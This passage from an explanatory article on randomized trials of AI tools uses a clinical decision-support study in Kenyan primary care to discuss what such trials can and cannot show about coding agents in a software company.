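A tool that catches fewer errors over time may seem to be getting worse when its users are making fewer errors. In the logs, among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that triggered an initial red alert, the most serious kind, fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes.

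OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, recruited the raters and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only documentation, so some of the improvement may be in how clinicians wrote up a visit. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the groups. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports similar results from a later randomized trial of more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, with better clinical decisions but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes.

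### What randomizing access can't show

A trial measures the effect of having the tool, which depends on how people use it. In the first month at Penda, clinicians who saw the alerts resolved only slightly more of the serious ones than those who didn't, and the company then began coaching them. If the shop gave agents to half of its developers and few of them used the agents, it would find little difference between the two groups, whatever the agents' error rate.

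Separating the groups also takes some work. Penda excluded 1,166 visits in which a patient saw clinicians from both groups, usually at a change of shift. In a software company, people from both groups review each other's code and edit the same files. Each escaped error has to be traced to the right team, and tracing mistakes blur the comparison. Randomizing whole teams with separate code reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

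The result is also an average for one version of one tool, and a company that follows its teams for 90 days may be using a newer model by the end.

A trial also doesn't show why the groups differ, for example whether the agents write worse code or reviewers are overwhelmed by the volume. A company could test the second explanation by randomizing the review rules as well as the tool. The trial also can't show what caused an individual error. It would count the refund bug as one escaped error in the group with agents, and someone would still have to read the request, the transcript and the code to find out why the customer got $49.70.
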